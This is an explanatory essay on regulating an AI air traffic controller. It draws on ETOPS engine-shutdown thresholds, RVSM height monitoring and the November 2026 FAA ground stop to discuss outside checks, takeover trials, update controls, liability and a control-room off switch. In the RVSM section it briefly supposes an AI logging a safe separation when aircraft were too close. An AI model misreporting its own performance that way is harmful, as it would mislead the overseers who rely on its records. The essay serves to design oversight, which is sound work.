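Aviation regulators have relaxed a safety limit in steps before. Twin-engine jets once had to stay within 60 minutes of an airport in case an engine stopped, but by about 2000 they routinely flew 180 minutes away, according to Defense Daily. The rules, known as ETOPS, tie the permitted distance to how often engines shut down in flight. The table shows the shutdown-rate thresholds in the FAA's *Extended Operations (ETOPS)*. The last column multiplies each threshold by the length of the diversion, using 240 minutes as an example for the last row.

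| Longest diversion | Shutdowns allowed per 1,000 engine-hours | Chance that the other engine stops on the way |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 120 minutes | 0.05, with fixes that would bring it to 0.02 | 1 in 10,000 |
| Up to 180 minutes | 0.02 | 1 in 17,000 |
| Beyond 180 minutes | 0.01 | 1 in 25,000 |

The thresholds tighten faster than the distances grow, so the risk on a diversion falls. At the highest shutdown rate permitted for 180-minute diversions, one of the two engines stops about 4 times in 100,000 flight hours. If engines fail independently, an aircraft that always flew at the farthest permitted point would lose both about 2.4 times in a billion hours. That rate is too low to measure directly, but single shutdowns are common enough to count.

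The usual route to approval requires at least 250,000 engine-hours of service across the world fleet, which 31 twinjets each flying 4,000 hours a year would log in about a year. An engine model at the limit of 0.02 shutdowns per 1,000 engine-hours would average five shutdowns over that period. A model with twice that rate would average ten, but would still have five or fewer about 7% of the time. The manufacturer generally also has to find the cause of each shutdown and show that its fix works, though the FAA waives this requirement if the overall rate is low enough. A flight test then has to show that a crew can divert safely with one engine out and other systems failing.

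Approval of the aircraft does not by itself let an airline fly these routes, and the world fleet has to keep meeting set rates after approval. According to a copy of the FAA's reporting rules on CustomsMobile, these rates are measured as a 12-month rolling average and, for approvals up to 180 minutes, are the same as those in the table.

Aircraft with no service record can also qualify through a faster process. The manufacturer must show how it has dealt with relevant problems on its earlier aircraft, test the new engine and fly diversions of the maximum length. ETOPS aircraft also need extra protection, including at least three independent sources of electrical power. Supporters quoted in AOPA's *Turbine Pilot* argue that such measures make twinjets safer on remote routes than aircraft with three or four engines.

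An AI controller's authority could likewise depend on its provider keeping the rate of some common event low. Dangerous instructions would be the obvious event to count, but two experts can disagree about whether an instruction was dangerous, while an engine shutdown is a plain fact. Engineers also work hard to make an aircraft's two engines fail independently, so the accident rate can be estimated from the shutdown rate mostly by multiplication. Nobody has a comparable formula for estimating collisions from dangerous instructions, and copies of one AI in neighbouring sectors are not independent at all. Finally, an attentive human controller can make a poor AI look safe, whereas a pilot's skill can't hide an engine shutdown.

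### How aircraft came to fly 1,000 feet apart

In the other precedent, regulators halved a safety margin, the vertical distance required between aircraft at high altitude. Altimeters become less accurate with height, so from 1960 aircraft above 29,000 feet generally had to stay 2,000 feet apart vertically. ICAO's *Manual on a 300 m (1 000 ft) Vertical Separation Minimum* (2012) says that several attempts to reduce this distance failed, mainly because nobody had a clear method of assessing the risk. Fuel shortages in the 1970s made a reduction more pressing, and several countries began detailed studies in 1982.

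The proposed limits ranged from 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁹ fatal accidents per flight hour, based mostly on past accidents projected forward with an allowance for improvement. ICAO settled on 2.5×10⁻⁹ for errors in height-keeping. When the North Atlantic became the first region to halve the spacing, in 1997, its planners added the overall target of 5×10⁻⁹ because ICAO's limit didn't cover mistakes by crews and controllers. Other regions followed over the next 14 years.

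The change, called RVSM, relies on measurements from outside the aircraft. If an altimeter reads wrongly, the crew, the controller and TCAS all receive the same wrong height, so none of them can detect the error. PARMO's *Safety Seminar* (2026), from the agency that monitors heights over the Pacific, explains how monitors compare the aircraft's true height, from satellite navigation or ground antennas, with weather data. In September 2025, they found a small Cessna jet at least 900 feet from the height its altimeter showed, nearly the full spacing between aircraft. Failed rubber hoses caused the error, and mechanics repaired them within five days. Monitors have opened 278 such cases in US domestic airspace since March 2016.

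An AI controller needs the same kind of outside check. Someone other than its developer should use radar data to calculate how close aircraft came to each other and how much margin each instruction left, because an AI that misreads a position could log a safe distance when the aircraft were too close.

RVSM is a less reassuring precedent for what happens after a bad result. Over the North Atlantic, the estimated vertical risk was 33.1×10⁻⁹ in 2024 and 22×10⁻⁹ in 2025, more than four times the target. At 2025 traffic levels, the target is equivalent to one fatal accident in about 83 years, and the 2025 estimate to one in 19. Two aircraft that spent a long time at the wrong height account for 44% of the 2025 estimate, but without them it would still be 12.4×10⁻⁹. According to PARMO, the Pacific also missed the target in 2024, while ICAO's 2025 estimate for another region is 2.2×10⁻⁹, well within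 the target.

Flights over the North Atlantic continued with 1,000 feet of vertical separation, and none had an accident there in 2025. Regional planners are extending satellite surveillance so that controllers notice aircraft at the wrong height sooner. They are also revising the risk model so that long events count for less, and ICAO's *Safety Performance Measures & Targets* (2026) lists a review of whether the target is realistic. The revision may well be justified, since the model predates today's surveillance. But a target does not work as a condition for granting or keeping authority if the people in charge can miss it for years and then change the calculation. For an AI, the regulator should decide in advance what happens if the target is missed, and someone independent should approve any change to the calculation.

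Faults could also spread differently with AI control than with RVSM. An altimeter error usually affects one aircraft and changes slowly, over months. Air traffic control can keep that aircraft out of RVSM airspace until somebody repairs it. A faulty update to an AI could reach every sector overnight. Returning to 2,000-foot vertical separation everywhere would be much harder than excluding one aircraft, because RVSM doubled capacity, by PARMO's estimate, and airlines have had years to fill it.

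### Taking over from an AI

Every gate after the first two assumes that a person can take control back. EASA warns that "simply placing a human 'in the loop' is not enough", and tells authorities to ask whether the person's role is realistic when something goes wrong.

In an experiment Metzger and Parasuraman reported in 2001, controllers were worse at detecting conflicts when they only monitored traffic than when they controlled it. In 2005, they gave experienced controllers a tool that warned of conflicts. While the tool was reliable, the controllers performed better and had less work. When it missed a conflict, they were worse at spotting it than controllers who had no tool.

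These were simulator sessions in which people still had something to do, so the results probably understate how hard it would be to take over from an AI that had run a sector for months. The sessions also can't show how skills fade, and the closest evidence on that comes from pilots. In 2014, Casner and colleagues tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator and found that their hand-flying had held up fairly well, even when they rarely practised it. The pilots had more trouble with mental tasks, such as keeping track of their position without a map display and recognising a failed instrument, and a controller's job consists almost entirely of mental tasks.

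Controllers will also get little practice. If a controller works 1,500 hours a year and the AI is in charge for 95% of them, the controller handles traffic for 75 hours. A cautious manager would schedule those hours for quiet periods, when mistakes matter least, so the controller would get no practice with the traffic that is hardest to take over. Simulators can supply busy traffic, but a controller who knows a failure is coming within the hour is in a different state of mind from one who hasn't seen a failure for a year.

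A useful takeover trial would let the AI run for a full shift without trouble, then make it fail without warning, sometimes with no alarm. Testers would measure how long the controller takes to notice the failure, work out where each aircraft is going and give a first correct instruction. Showing that fewer than 1% of takeovers fail would take about 300 successful takeovers in a row.

### When the traffic is too much for people

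If an AI manages more aircraft than a person can, even a skilled and attentive controller can't take over all of them when it stops. Suppose a person can manage 15 aircraft in a sector and the AI manages 30. If the AI stops, the controller has to keep 435 pairs of aircraft apart instead of 105. If each aircraft spends 15 minutes in the sector and neighbouring sectors immediately stop sending more, the number of aircraft takes seven and a half minutes to fall to 15. If the neighbouring sectors run the same AI and it has failed there too, they can't take the aircraft leaving this one.

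The provider could limit the AI to the traffic that its fallback can handle, but that would remove much of the reason for buying it. It could also install separate, simpler automation to keep aircraft apart while the traffic thins out, but that system would need its own safety case. Three standby controllers could cover 15 sectors if the AI failed in only one or two at a time, but a fault that affected every sector would require 15 controllers, and employing that many would save little.

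A large network outage in the United States on 13 November 2026 shows what a fallback has to cope with, although no AI was involved. A flood of data disrupted radar feeds and radio at 17 of the FAA's 22 en-route centres, and the FAA stopped departures nationwide from about 3:30 p.m. to 8:15 p.m. Associated Press' *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (2026) calls it the longest nationwide ground stop in 25 years and reports that officials found no sign of a cyberattack. About 3,500 aircraft were in the air when it began. According to Halldale Group's *FAA Statement on Nationwide Ground Stop* (2026), all of them landed safely because some radar and radio kept working and controllers could still track and talk to them.

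The controllers had two advantages they would have lost if an AI had been in charge. They were already handling the traffic, so they knew where each aircraft was and what they had told it to do. They also had no more aircraft than people can manage. An AI that depended on the same radar feeds could have failed at all 17 centres within minutes, leaving people to take over everywhere at once with poor radar.

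PBS News' *Thousands of flights canceled as airlines work to recover* (2026) notes that the previous nationwide stop, in January 2023, also followed a computer failure at the FAA. Because two such failures occurred in under four years, a provider should expect to use its fallback and should practise it on working days.

### Monitoring and updates

After approval, the provider has to notice if the AI gets worse. EASA lists declining performance, changes in the data, cyber threats, misuse and unexpected behaviour among the things to watch for. The alarm threshold should be low enough to catch a decline early but high enough to avoid constant false alarms. If an AI normally makes two reportable errors a month, an alarm set to go off at six or more errors in a month would do so by chance about once in five years. If the true error rate tripled, the alarm would have a 55% chance of going off in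 the first month.

Reports from people are a poor basis for such limits. Reported events over the North Atlantic rose by 38% in 2025, mostly because of a change in how crews receive their route clearances, and part of the rise may reflect better reporting. Software that detects errors from radar data, using the same definitions of an error in sectors run by people and by the AI, would allow a fairer comparison. Controllers should still report problems the software can't detect, such as an instruction that was legal but made no sense. Every centre that uses the model should get these reports, since the model has the same flaws everywhere.

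Each update needs its own approval steps, because evidence about one version does not automatically apply to the next. The provider could run the new version in shadow operation beside the old one, on the same live traffic. If an update changes 1% of 5,000 instructions a day, reviewers have a manageable 50 differences to examine daily. The new version could then take over one quiet sector while the old one stays ready. As a precedent for notifying the regulator, the faster route to ETOPS approval requires manufacturers to tell the FAA about a proposed fix early enough for the agency to review it before they apply it.

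The November outage shows why starting in one place may not be enough. L3Harris, the FAA's network contractor, had been installing a new router at a single radio site in Arkansas. Hanson (2026), in *New ground stop details emerge ahead of Duffy, FAA chief grilling*, reports that L3Harris blamed an incompatibility between two types of router and said that switching a circuit from copper to fibre had made the problem worse. A trial in one sector limits the harm only if that sector cannot disturb the others. The FAA then switched off the responsible function on about 60 similar routers without waiting for each to fail. A provider should be able to switch off an AI feature in the same way.

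Security fixes make this harder, because weeks of shadow operation would leave a known flaw unpatched. AI tools now find software flaws quickly, and organisations are rushing to patch them before attackers exploit them, but rushed patches can themselves cause outages. Keeping the security software separate from the model would let engineers patch it without changing how the AI controls traffic. If that isn't possible, the centre could cut traffic to what human controllers can handle until the new version has passed its tests.

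### Who answers for an instruction

While a person approves every instruction, that person is formally responsible for it. This is fair only if the person has the time and information to refuse. A controller who approves an instruction every 10 seconds is not really deciding anything, but would still be the easiest person to blame. EASA lists "who remains responsible" among the questions authorities should ask about advanced automation, but has not yet answered it.

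The outage shows how quickly responsibility can become divided among several parties, even without AI. The router's manufacturer said the router "functioned as it was configured by the installer". L3Harris later pointed to incompatible routers and asked the manufacturer for new software. The transportation secretary criticised L3Harris for taking too long to find the problem. In *FAA head details causes behind November national ground stop*, Chappell (2026) reports FAA administrator Bryan Bedford saying that a contractor accidentally triggered the stop while trying to solve a network problem. Bedford still said he took full responsibility himself.

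An AI controller would add the model's developer and the suppliers of its data to that list, and finding the cause of a bad instruction may be much harder than finding a faulty router. Lanzi and colleagues suggest working through scenarios that lead to a dispute over liability the way engineers work through scenarios that lead to an accident. Before each gate, the regulator could take one such scenario, for example a late weather update that makes the AI turn two aircraft towards each other, and require the parties to agree in writing who would be liable.

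The agreement also has to name who can switch the AI off. This should be someone on duty in the control room, who can do it without asking a manager or having to justify the delays to airlines afterwards. Otherwise the person most likely to notice a problem first has a reason to wait.
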